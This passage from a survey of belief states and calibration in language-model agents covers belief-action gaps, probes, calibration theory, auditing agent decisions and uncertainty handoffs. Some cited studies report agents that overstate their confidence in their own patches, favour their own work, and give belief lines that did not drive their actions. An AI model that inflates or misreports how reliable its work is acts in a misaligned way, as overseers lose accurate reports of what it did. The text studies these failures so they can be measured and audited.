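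Sin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), works as follows:

1. The simulator knows the rules of the puzzle. After each observation, it rules out every hidden answer that contradicts the evidence, which gives the exact posterior (the correct belief after that evidence).
2. A program called the teacher uses this posterior to calculate the value of each action. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its chance of being right, less a small penalty for the time taken. The value of lifting a cup is the average value of the positions it could lead to.
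3. The teacher turns these values into probabilities, giving better actions higher ones.
4. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives to the action the agent chose.
5. The agent samples several possible turns from the same history, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

With two cups left, an immediate answer is worth ln 0.5 = −0.69 before the time penalty, while another lift lets the agent answer with certainty one step later. A lift therefore earns a reward close to 0, and either answer earns −7.42, wherever the cylinder is. Once only one cup is possible, an unnecessary lift incurs only a small time penalty. The reward doesn't depend on the belief line, but training adjusts the line along with the rest of the turn.

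Sin and colleagues used this method to train three small open models that accept images and text. The training tasks, called HiddenGames, included the cups puzzle and Minesweeper. The researchers also tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window. In RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens. They counted the evidence as sufficient when the exact posterior gave one answer a probability of at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so there they counted it as sufficient once the agent had met all of a task's evidence requirements.

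Untrained models that wrote belief lines submitted an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their line still listed several answers. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. The table compares the trained agents with untrained ones that wrote no belief line.

| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, untrained | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
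| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, trained | 51% | 12% | 74% |
| Change in accuracy from answering with more evidence | +26.7 points | +15.8 points | +31.8 points |
| Change in accuracy at the same level of evidence | −8.5 points | −2.8 points | +0.3 points |

Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average. When Sin and colleagues trained the models with a similar learning method but rewarded only the final answer, accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

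Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agents improved mainly by acting on their belief lines. The agents didn't learn to choose more informative steps, and their belief lines didn't become consistently more accurate. Over all turns, the lines matched the posterior more often after training in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and less often in the other five.

However, training did improve the beliefs in situations that both trained and untrained agents reached and where several answers were still possible. In every comparison Sin and colleagues made of these situations, the trained agents' lines were more often exact. For one model on the tabletop tasks, which include the cups puzzle, the share of exact lines rose from 46% to 85%. The overall averages don't show this improvement because trained agents continue for longer and reach situations that untrained agents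 seldom see. Sin and colleagues estimate that acting on the line explains 53% to 83% of the drop in early answers on the tabletop tasks, and that the rest came from agents less often narrowing the line to one answer too soon.

Rewarding only the belief line didn't help. One model trained this way was no more accurate on HiddenGames than an untrained model that wrote belief lines, and its accuracy on RoboQuest was 19.7%, compared with 34.0%. When asked to check its first answer before submitting it, an untrained agent gathered more evidence in only 2% to 17% of cases on the tabletop tasks.

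An agent that acts on its stated belief will do so even when the belief is wrong. On the tabletop tasks, the trained agents' final line listed a single answer in 83% of the episodes they answered, but that answer was right only 57% of the time, and only 70% of the time when the evidence was sufficient. The share of all episodes in which an agent gave a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. In these episodes, the agent had usually misread an observation and dropped the true answer from its line. An auditor who checked only whether the actions matched the lines would miss these errors.

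### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how much an agent loses by not acting on its belief. Let b be the agent's belief, g(s, a) the value it places on taking action a in state s, and a* the action it took. The average regret is

Δ = Σₛ b(s) · [maxₐ g(s, a) − g(s, a*)]

This compares the agent's action with the best action for each possible state. It is the sum of two parts, Δ = R + I. The first part is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses because it didn't take the best action under its own belief:

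R = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · g(s, a) − Σₛ b(s) · g(s, a*)

The second part, I, is the value of perfect information, with the agent's own values g in place of the reward.

In Tiger, an agent with one action left and a belief of 0.85 about which door hides the tiger should listen, which is worth −1. Opening the door that is probably safe is worth −6.5. An agent that knew where the tiger was would earn 10. If the agent opens the door, its average regret is 16.5, of which 5.5 is the belief-action gap and 11 is the value of perfect information. If it listens, its regret is 11 and the gap is zero.

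Okcu and colleagues applied this measure to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from 2025. For each decision, the model received a map of a 9 × 9 grid and chose a move towards a key, a locked door or a goal. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to estimate its belief about the agent's position and whether the agent had the key or had opened the door. They estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from the actions an agent chooses. They made both estimates for moves the model chose without reasoning, and again for moves it chose after writing out its reasoning.

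| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its belief, even though the belief became less precise. This is hard to establish from their data because the grid was fully observable. The map showed where the agent was, and the prompt specified whether it had the key. A correct belief would therefore have had no spread, and perfect information would have had no value. The spread must come from errors in the model, the probe or both.

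The probes were imprecise enough to account for much of it. On states left out of their training, they identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. Accuracy may have fallen because, by the end of its reasoning, the model had less need to represent its position in the few activations that the probes read.

A blurred probe can also make the gap look smaller. Suppose an agent in Tiger has to open a door, believes with 97% confidence that the tiger is on the left, and opens the left door anyway. The gap is 103 points, and perfect information is worth 3.3. If a blurred probe reads the same belief as 50%, both doors look equally good, so the measured gap is zero and perfect information appears to be worth 55. As in the grid, the measured gap falls and the measured value of information rises, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

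Inferring an agent's values from its actions can also hide a gap between its stated beliefs and those actions. In Tiger with one action left, opening a door that the agent believes is safe with probability 0.85 is a mistake when the penalty is 100, but it would be the best action if the penalty were below about 63. A researcher who infers the agent's values from its actions may conclude that it assigns a lower penalty to the tiger, and then find no gap. In the grid, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves on unfamiliar states without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set fitted the moves better.

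Their simpler tests provide clearer evidence that the model doesn't always use what it can report. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning, asked it about its surroundings and forced it to choose a move. The correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed. So most of these changes in move didn't come from correcting a mistake about the map, at least not one these questions could detect.

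Changing the model's written reasoning had a much larger effect than changing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or higher. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than shifting them in a random direction did.

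### When the information really is hidden

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models on games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent whose strategy it had to infer. The others were a 20-card version of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to hide this from the others.

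Sobotka and colleagues compared two estimates of each model's belief, one from linear probes trained on the model's activations and the other from asking the model directly. The probes were usually more accurate for four of the five hidden facts tested, such as an opponent's card or strategy. The researchers conclude that the models encode more information than their answers show. However, the probes were trained on the correct answers from hundreds or thousands of earlier games, while the models had no such training before they answered. That training may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

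Both kinds of belief drifted away from Bayes' rule as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between the actual changes in log odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. In Tiger, for example, each sound from the left should add ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 to the log odds of "left", and each from the right should subtract 1.73. For beliefs read by probes, the coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games.

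A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct updates, because an agent whose changes are always half the correct size still has a perfect correlation of 1. In Tiger, such an agent's belief would rise from 0.50 to only 0.70 after one sound. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the changes. In the repeated game, Llama 3.1 70B changed its belief by about the right amount at first and by too little later.

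One test of whether the beliefs affected the models' choices was to shift the activations in the direction that a probe associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials in the repeated game, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make if the new belief were true, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt as text changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently earn them more points.

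The order of the options partly explains why. The models often gave the best reply to the opponent's estimated strategy a probability above 0.9 when it was listed first, but a much lower one when it was listed second. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias without removing it. A developer who noticed only the poor choices might try to improve the model's beliefs, when shuffling the options would reveal a simpler problem, the model's sensitivity to their order.

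### Reasoning before or after the action

A model's written reasoning can influence its action only if the model writes the reasoning first. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares driving models that write their reasoning first with models that choose an action first and then explain it. These texts describe what the camera shows and what the car should do, not beliefs over hidden states, but written beliefs raise the same question of whether the text influences the action.

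In one experiment, researchers took a model that reasons before choosing directions in a parking garage and replaced its reasoning with an unrelated text, leaving the camera image unchanged. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they instead kept the model's description of the scene but randomly reversed the directions in it, the score fell to 16.80%.

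This shows that the text can control the choice of direction. It shows less about the reasoning that leads to that choice, because the usual text ends by stating the decision, and the model may copy it. The text had less influence on a second task, plotting a path, where the unrelated text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters.

Models that decided first scored 74.50% at choosing directions, slightly better than the 73.49% scored by a model trained without any written reasoning. Lin and colleagues also trained one model on an equal mixture of the two orders, reasoning first and deciding first. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. In a robot manipulation test, the success rate was 62.0% without written reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the decision first.

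Reasoning first sometimes works better than deciding first. When Lin and colleagues trained the driving model on shorter, better-organized reasoning, reasoning first reduced the average path error to 1.74 meters, compared with 1.80 for a model that decided first. It also raised the score of their weakest driving model from 63.73% to 68.89%. The answer to their title question therefore depends on the design. Written reasoning can affect the decision, along with the image, only if the model writes it before deciding.

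### What an auditor can check

An auditor examining a bad decision wants to know whether the agent started with the wrong assumptions, misused the evidence, overlooked a possibility or chose badly given what it believed. The form of the agent's belief determines how many of these questions the auditor can answer.

| Question | Logged posterior | Verbal belief | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the prior reasonable? | Read the first entry | Only if the agent wrote it down | Estimate it from activations before the first observation |
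| Was the update correct? | Recalculate it | Check whether the agent kept or contradicted the evidence | Compare changes with Bayes' rule over many decisions |
| Is a hypothesis missing? | Look for absent states and unexpected observations | Look for alternatives dropped without evidence | Test only for hypotheses the probe can detect |
| Did the choice fit the belief? | Calculate the belief-action gap | Look for clear contradictions | Estimate the gap, including the probe's errors |

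Tiger places the tiger at random, so an agent's prior is wrong if its log begins at 0.70 for "left". If the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.95 after one sound, the agent is treating its hearing as 95% accurate. A belief that doesn't change can also be a sign of error, as when Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine left its belief about a computer unchanged after a failed break-in.

To recalculate an update, an auditor needs the posteriors, the actions, the observations, and the probability the agent's model gives to each observation. An auditor who has only the posteriors can check the choices but can't tell whether the evidence supported the beliefs. The observations can also suggest that a hypothesis is missing, as when sounds in Tiger disagree too often, but they don't show which one.

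An auditor also needs the payoffs to check the choice. If the log records that an agent opened a door at a belief of 0.85 when it could have kept listening, the auditor can use the payoffs to calculate that it gave up 12.7 points on average. Okcu and colleagues inferred agents' values from their behavior, but an auditor who has the payoffs doesn't need to.

A verbal belief can be just as informative in puzzles like the cups and Wordle, where the list of remaining answers gives the exact posterior. In Tiger, the list is always "Possible: left, right", so an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the agent should have opened a door. The auditor could still detect when an agent drops a hypothesis without evidence, as DeepSeek R1 dropped the correct code in Mastermind.

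A probe is useful when an agent doesn't state its beliefs or when its statements are unreliable. But the auditor needs access to the agent's activations and examples with known answers. A probe trained to distinguish "left" from "right" can't reveal that the agent suspects its hearing is broken. Since a single reading may be wrong, probes are better suited to finding a pattern over many decisions than to explaining one decision.

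### How the belief relates to the decision

A stated belief, even a correct and complete one, explains a decision only if the agent used it. What an auditor can infer depends on whether the belief is the only input to the policy (the part of the agent that chooses the action), one of several inputs, or a report made alongside the decision.

**The belief is the only input.** The Belief-State Engine and ABBEL, the agent that rewrites a summary after every step, come closest to this arrangement. The policy also receives the goal or instructions, but the belief is its only information about past events. If the belief doesn't mention an observation, the auditor can infer that the observation could have affected the choice only by changing what the belief does say. The auditor can also edit the logged belief, rerun the policy on it and see whether the choice changes.

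Even with this arrangement, the policy may ignore the belief's probabilities, favor the first action on the list, or rely on what the language model learned in training. The wording of a verbal belief can also affect the choice. The auditor can test for wording and order effects by rephrasing the belief and reordering the actions without changing their meaning. In Agent-BRACE, the policy also receives the latest observation, so the auditor has to consider whether it influenced the action directly.

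Before each action, Sin and colleagues' agents receive their previous belief line and the full history of actions and observations, then write a new line. If the new line agrees with the action, an auditor can't conclude that the line caused the action, because both might come from the same internal calculation. To find out, the auditor has to change the line while keeping the history fixed, as Lin and colleagues did with written reasoning.

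An auditor can get weaker evidence from a log of many decisions, without changing the agent's input. If the agent relies on its line, an auditor who knows the line should be able to predict the action almost as well without knowing how strong the real evidence is. Sin and colleagues' results on the tabletop tasks fit this. When the line listed one answer, trained agents submitted an answer on 78.5% of the turns with insufficient evidence and 78.6% of those with sufficient evidence.

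On a wider set of HiddenGames tasks, one trained model behaved differently. When its line listed one answer, it submitted an answer on 32% of the turns where several answers were still possible and on 66% of the turns where only one was. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but the model may also have used evidence that its line left out, in which case an auditor would be wrong to treat the line as the full reason for its decisions.

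**The belief is reported separately from the decision.** Changing the report would not have changed the action. This is the case when a model decides first and explains afterward, when the belief comes from a probe or a question asked in a separate run, and when a Bayes filter runs alongside an agent without passing it any probabilities. An auditor can learn from these reports what the evidence supported or what information the model could provide, but not what the decision was based on.

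A model that explains an action after choosing it may also fit the explanation to the action, because it can read its choice. Asking it separately, without revealing the action, avoids this problem. But the model may work out the answer only because someone asked. In Okcu and colleagues' three wall cases, an auditor therefore couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the wall or had never considered it when it chose its move.

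## Are agents' probabilities calibrated, and does calibration improve decisions?

Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem has one action left and has heard one sound from the left. The correct probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, so the agent should listen again. If it reports 0.97 instead, it calculates that opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 points on average and opens it. This actually scores 5.5 points less on average than listening. The agent's belief-action gap is zero because it chose the best action given its stated belief. The loss comes from poor calibration, since the tiger is on the left only 85% of the time when the agent says 97%.

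Too little confidence also makes decisions worse. With one action left, opening a door is worthwhile only at a belief above 0.9. An agent that has heard two sounds from the left and reports 0.85 instead of 0.97 therefore listens when it should open a door, and gives up 7.7 points. But a calibration error matters only if it changes the agent's action. An agent that reports 0.88 instead of 0.85 still listens, so it loses nothing.

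### Resolution and proper scoring rules

The agent that always reports 50% is calibrated, but its forecast is no help in choosing a door. It lacks resolution, meaning that it doesn't separate the occasions when the tiger is probably on the left from those when it probably isn't. The average Brier score depends on both properties:

Brier score = 2 · E[(c − q)²] − 2 · E[(q − q̄)²] + 2 · q̄ · (1 − q̄)

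Here c is the stated probability of "left", q is how often the tiger is on the left when the forecaster says c, and q̄ is how often it is on the left overall. E is the average over all forecasts. The first term is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, and the third depends only on the problem and is 0.5 in Tiger.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Value of the last action |
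|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −1.0 |
| Hears one sound, says 85% | 0 | 0.245 | 0.255 | −1.0 |
| Hears one sound, says 97% | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.284 | −6.5 |
| Hears two sounds, reports the correct belief | 0 | 0.329 | 0.171 | +4.7 |

(The last column leaves out the penalties for earlier listening.)

The forecaster that gives 97% has a much better Brier score than the one that always gives 50%, but an agent that acts on the 97% forecasts does worse. The Brier score is equivalent to an average loss over bets whose break-even probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The overconfident forecaster does well on most of those bets, but in Tiger the break-even probability is 0.9, where its error leads to large losses. So a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions for a particular set of payoffs.

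The Brier score is still useful for training because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is

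1 − q · (1 − q) − (c − q)²

This is highest at c = q. After one sound in Tiger, reporting 0.85 scores 0.873 on average and reporting 0.97 scores 0.858. The logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome is another strictly proper score. The absolute error |c − Y| is not proper, and training on it can by itself cause hypothesis collapse. After one sound its expected value is 0.85 − 0.7c, which is lowest at c = 1, so an agent trained to minimize it would learn to report certainty when the probability is 85%.

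### What calibration guarantees about decisions

The main theoretical link between calibration and decisions uses the idea of swap regret. This is the most an agent could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing one action with another, such as listening every time it opened a door. If a is the action the agent took, y is the outcome and U is the payoff, the swap regret is

max over σ of E[U(σ(a), y) − U(a, y)]

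where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state a result they credit to Foster and Vohra: forecasts are calibrated if and only if no agent that picks the best action for each forecast has any swap regret, whatever its payoffs. For forecasts that are only nearly calibrated, *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that swap regret shrinks along with the calibration error.

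The agent that reports 97% after one sound has a swap regret of 5.5, the amount it would gain by replacing "open" with "listen". *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) proves that swap regret always equals the agent's gain from correcting its forecasts, which here means treating each 97% as 85%.

This guarantee is limited. An agent that relies on the 50% forecaster also has no swap regret, because it always listens, and opening a door instead would lower its expected payoff from −1 to −45. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows only the forecast. Suppose the agent's hearing is 95% accurate in one building and 75% accurate in another, and it visits both equally often. Reporting 85% after one sound is then calibrated overall, and the agent listens in both buildings for a payoff of −1. If it took the building into account, it would open a door in the first, for an expected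 payoff of 4.5, and average 1.75 across the two.

The theorem also covers single choices, where the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. In the longer Tiger game, an agent with calibrated beliefs can still open a door too early if it plans only one sound ahead.

Full calibration is also hard to achieve or check when a forecast covers many facts. If an agent gives a probability for each of six computers, rounded to the nearest tenth, it can make about 1.8 million different forecasts. Full calibration requires each one to match the observed frequencies on the occasions when the agent makes it. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration, a weaker condition that requires only that a given set of decision makers can't tell the predicted distribution from the true one. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) explains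 why this is enough. If an agent's payoff estimates are right on average over the occasions when it takes a given action, it has nothing to gain by swapping that action for another.

For example, suppose an agent in Tiger says 80% on half of its turns and 60% on the other half, and the correct figure is 70% on both. The agent isn't calibrated, but with one action left it listens either way, and its forecasts average the correct 70%, so it is decision-calibrated for this problem. Like a plan graph, decision calibration is tied to the payoffs it was built for. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door falls from 100 to 20, opening becomes worth 1 point on average at the true 70%. The agent now opens a door when it says 80% but still listens when it says 60%, and each time it listens it scores 2 points less on average than it would by opening.

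*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) extends the result to forecasts that are only approximately decision-calibrated. If the error is at most ε, swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how steeply payoffs can vary. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible forecasts. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) addresses the harder problem of a single public forecaster serving many agents with different actions and payoffs.

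Bairaktari and colleagues address the problem that nobody can measure the worst possible swap regret from a sample of forecasts. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, a replacement rule chosen in hindsight can fit every outcome exactly. In one of their examples, a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to lose at least 1/9 of the payoff range, however many forecasts one collects. They have the agent round each forecast before acting on it, so that similar forecasts lead to the same action. They give a measure that bounds the loss of an agent that uses forecasts in roughly this way, and prove that one can estimate this measure from a sample with nearly the best possible accuracy. With an older measure that groups forecasts into bins, halving the estimation error takes about eight times as much data.

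### Probabilities about a hidden chess piece

An experiment can test an agent's beliefs directly if it records the hidden state. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The Regent is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the status to any other piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. A language model played against a simple program with a fixed policy. On each turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares it considered most likely to hold the opposing Regent, with a probability for each and one for all other pieces combined. The software logged every transfer.

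The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in 80 games. Joshi looked at captures where the model had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. The piece was the Regent in none of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games and in 1 of the 40 in a planned replication. The combined rate is 1 in 62, or 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 8.6%).

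Across all captures in the first batch, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a forecaster that gives every opposing piece the same probability. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99.3% of the difference in this batch and 98.7% in the replication. Joshi takes this as evidence that the model fails specifically when it acts on a belief about something hidden, because a generally overconfident model "would look bad everywhere". However, the Brier score squares each error, so a wrong forecast of 80% adds 64 times as much as a wrong forecast of 10%. A generally overconfident model would therefore also show most of its excess error in its most confident forecasts.

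Captures are also an unusual sample because, as Joshi points out, a piece is less likely to be the Regent if the opponent has left it where the model can take it. The scores over all turns avoid this problem, and they also favor the uniform forecaster. Once the Regent could have moved, the model's Brier score was worse than the uniform forecaster's by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. These scores cover only the 61% of turns on which the model gave a usable answer.

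No method that Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform forecast either, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. Yet the model reported high confidence where a calibrated agent would have spread its probability widely. It didn't necessarily miss clues that a better reasoner would have used, because the program moved its Regent at nearly random times and there may have been little to infer.

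Four other configurations, using three models from Google and OpenAI, did better on the high-confidence captures, with scores ranging from 2 correct out of 14 to 4 out of 8. Only the best and worst of the five configurations differ clearly. Joshi doesn't claim that the main result holds for all models, and reports that another benchmark ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of fifteen models.

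The game provides little evidence about how much overconfidence harmed the model's decisions, because the model's beliefs seem to have had little influence on its captures. When it had listed at least two squares, it captured a piece on one of them 26% of the time, about the rate expected from Joshi's matched random comparison. In one game it gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the Regent. The overconfidence would do more harm in a system that lets an agent act without approval whenever it reports more than 50% confidence.

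### Calibration over a whole task

Most calibration studies of language models use single questions, so they don't measure an agent's confidence over many steps. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models' calibration on fixed questions poorly predicted whether they acted consistently with their confidence. For example, models often failed to look up information when they were unsure.

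An agent that is calibrated about each step also isn't necessarily calibrated about the whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of ten independent steps a 95% chance of success. If any failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If it can notice failures and retry each failed step once, it succeeds 97.5% of the time, even though its confidence in a single attempt at a step is still 95%.

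In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve a programming task. They used 100 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and collected estimates before, during and after each attempt.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
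| Average estimate, 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after seeing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC after seeing the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models became less confident as they worked, but by about as much for successes as for failures. Claude's average estimate went from far too high to too low, but Claude did not get better at distinguishing successes from failures.

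Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve to convert stated probabilities into more accurate ones, worked much better. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 after Platt scaling, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate after grouping similar forecasts. But Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

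Even this kind of calibration can improve decisions. Suppose installing a correct patch earns 10 points and installing a faulty one loses 10. If an agent gives every patch a 73% chance of being correct, installing one appears to be worth 4.6 points. If only 35% are correct, installing one actually loses 3 points on average. An agent with corrected estimates near 35% installs none and breaks even. It needs resolution, the ability to tell correct patches from faulty ones, to earn anything from the correct ones. An agent that could do this perfectly would average 3.5 points per patch considered.

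Training can also improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report at every step its chance of completing a household task in ALFWorld. The agent attempted each task six times, and the result of each attempt determined the score for every estimate during it. Four versions of the reward lowered the calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, which is good calibration for a task with many steps.

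Much of this came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts take more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, counting one term per forecast as Hathidara does, while always forecasting 5.7% would score 0.054.

The agents did gain some resolution in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents mainly learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail. They didn't get measurably better at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though an agent trained on text adventures did improve at this in its first few steps. In ALFWorld, calibration also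 didn't help the agents complete more tasks. It would instead help an operator who uses the estimates to decide when a person should take over.

These studies measure confidence in success, while *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs about hidden facts. It compared seven open models' estimates with exact Bayesian answers after each new piece of evidence. Over 100 tosses of a biased coin, the models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction and sometimes matched Bayes' rule. Smaller models' forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

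In another task, the models read a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types of user had made them, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Better beliefs about the user's type didn't bring better predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the distance between the model's probabilities for the user's type and the Bayesian ones fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some gap was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used more detailed information about each type. Telling the models which type they had judged most likely improved some of their rating predictions, which suggests that part of the problem was that they weren't using their beliefs well.

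*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) measures calibration error at each turn of a conversation and finds that a user's attempts at persuasion can increase it. The paper also reports that a model trained to reduce this error was well calibrated across turns. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) designs tasks in which each turn adds information, and requires that confidence rise with the number of turns. This is reasonable as an average, but a calibrated agent's confidence must sometimes fall, as it does in Tiger whenever the second sound contradicts the first.

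### Passing uncertainty between components

An agent's calibrated belief doesn't help the next component if that component receives only a finished answer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this is a common fault in systems built from several models and tools. Suppose one component has to choose among three candidate search queries. It may give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases it sends the first query, so the next component receives the same text.

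The receiving component can estimate how reliable the query is, but an estimate based on the text alone must be the same whether the choice behind it was doubtful or well supported. Shi and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when a doubtful choice looks trustworthy because it arrives as a well-formed query, database field or answer. In Tiger, for example, the note "the tiger is on the left" could come from a component that heard one sound or from one that heard two.

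They propose sending a latent signal, taken from the first model's internal activations, along with the text. A developer could convert the activations to a score, compress them into a few vectors for the next model's input, or pass some of them on directly. Shi and colleagues object that a single confidence score doesn't show why an answer is doubtful, so it doesn't indicate whether the next component should search again, ask the user or try another tool.

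In their experiment, Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model, answered questions from the HotpotQA benchmark using a web search. They sampled 20 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. They labeled a question uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. They then tested how well a second component could predict this label from different kinds of messages.

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
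|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a latent signal | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The latent signal carried information that the other messages lacked. But the label measures how much the model's answers vary, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. The second component also only had to predict the label, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would verify more of the doubtful answers or finish more tasks.

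The result also doesn't show that explicit probabilities are inadequate. The researchers calculated the label from the frequencies of the sampled answers, so a message such as "answer A in 8 of 20 samples, answer B in 7, answer C in 5" would let the second component calculate the label exactly. Even a single number would have been enough if it had measured the spread of the answers. The low result for the confidence score therefore reflects the poor quality of that score. The latent signal's advantage is that it requires only one run, while the frequencies require 20.

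Explicit messages can also show what an agent is uncertain about. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to report one confidence for the evidence they have found and another for their answer. If confidence in the evidence is low, the next component can search again. A list of alternatives with probabilities would show it what to search for.

A written probability helps only if it is calibrated. If a component reports 0.97 after one sound, the receiving component opens the door. Without that number, it might have listened for itself. When two components report the same sound, the receiver may also count that evidence twice unless it knows what each probability is based on. Components can prevent this double counting by passing on their observations along with their probabilities.

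If the receiver is asked to judge the answer afresh, the handoff could still change its confidence just by changing who appears to have written the text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that language models are significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own patches, while Gemini favored GPT's patches over its own.

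A latent signal also requires access to the first model's activations and a second component trained to use them, so it won't work with most commercial models or between unrelated systems. Shi and colleagues accept these limits and recommend adding a readable summary if people need to inspect the handoff. An operator can check written probabilities against outcomes and correct them with Platt scaling, without access to either model. For most systems, the better default is to pass the main alternatives with calibrated probabilities and the evidence behind them. A latent signal could be worth adding where one developer controls both models and repeated sampling would take too long.

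## What does a full distribution add when the agent must be cautious?

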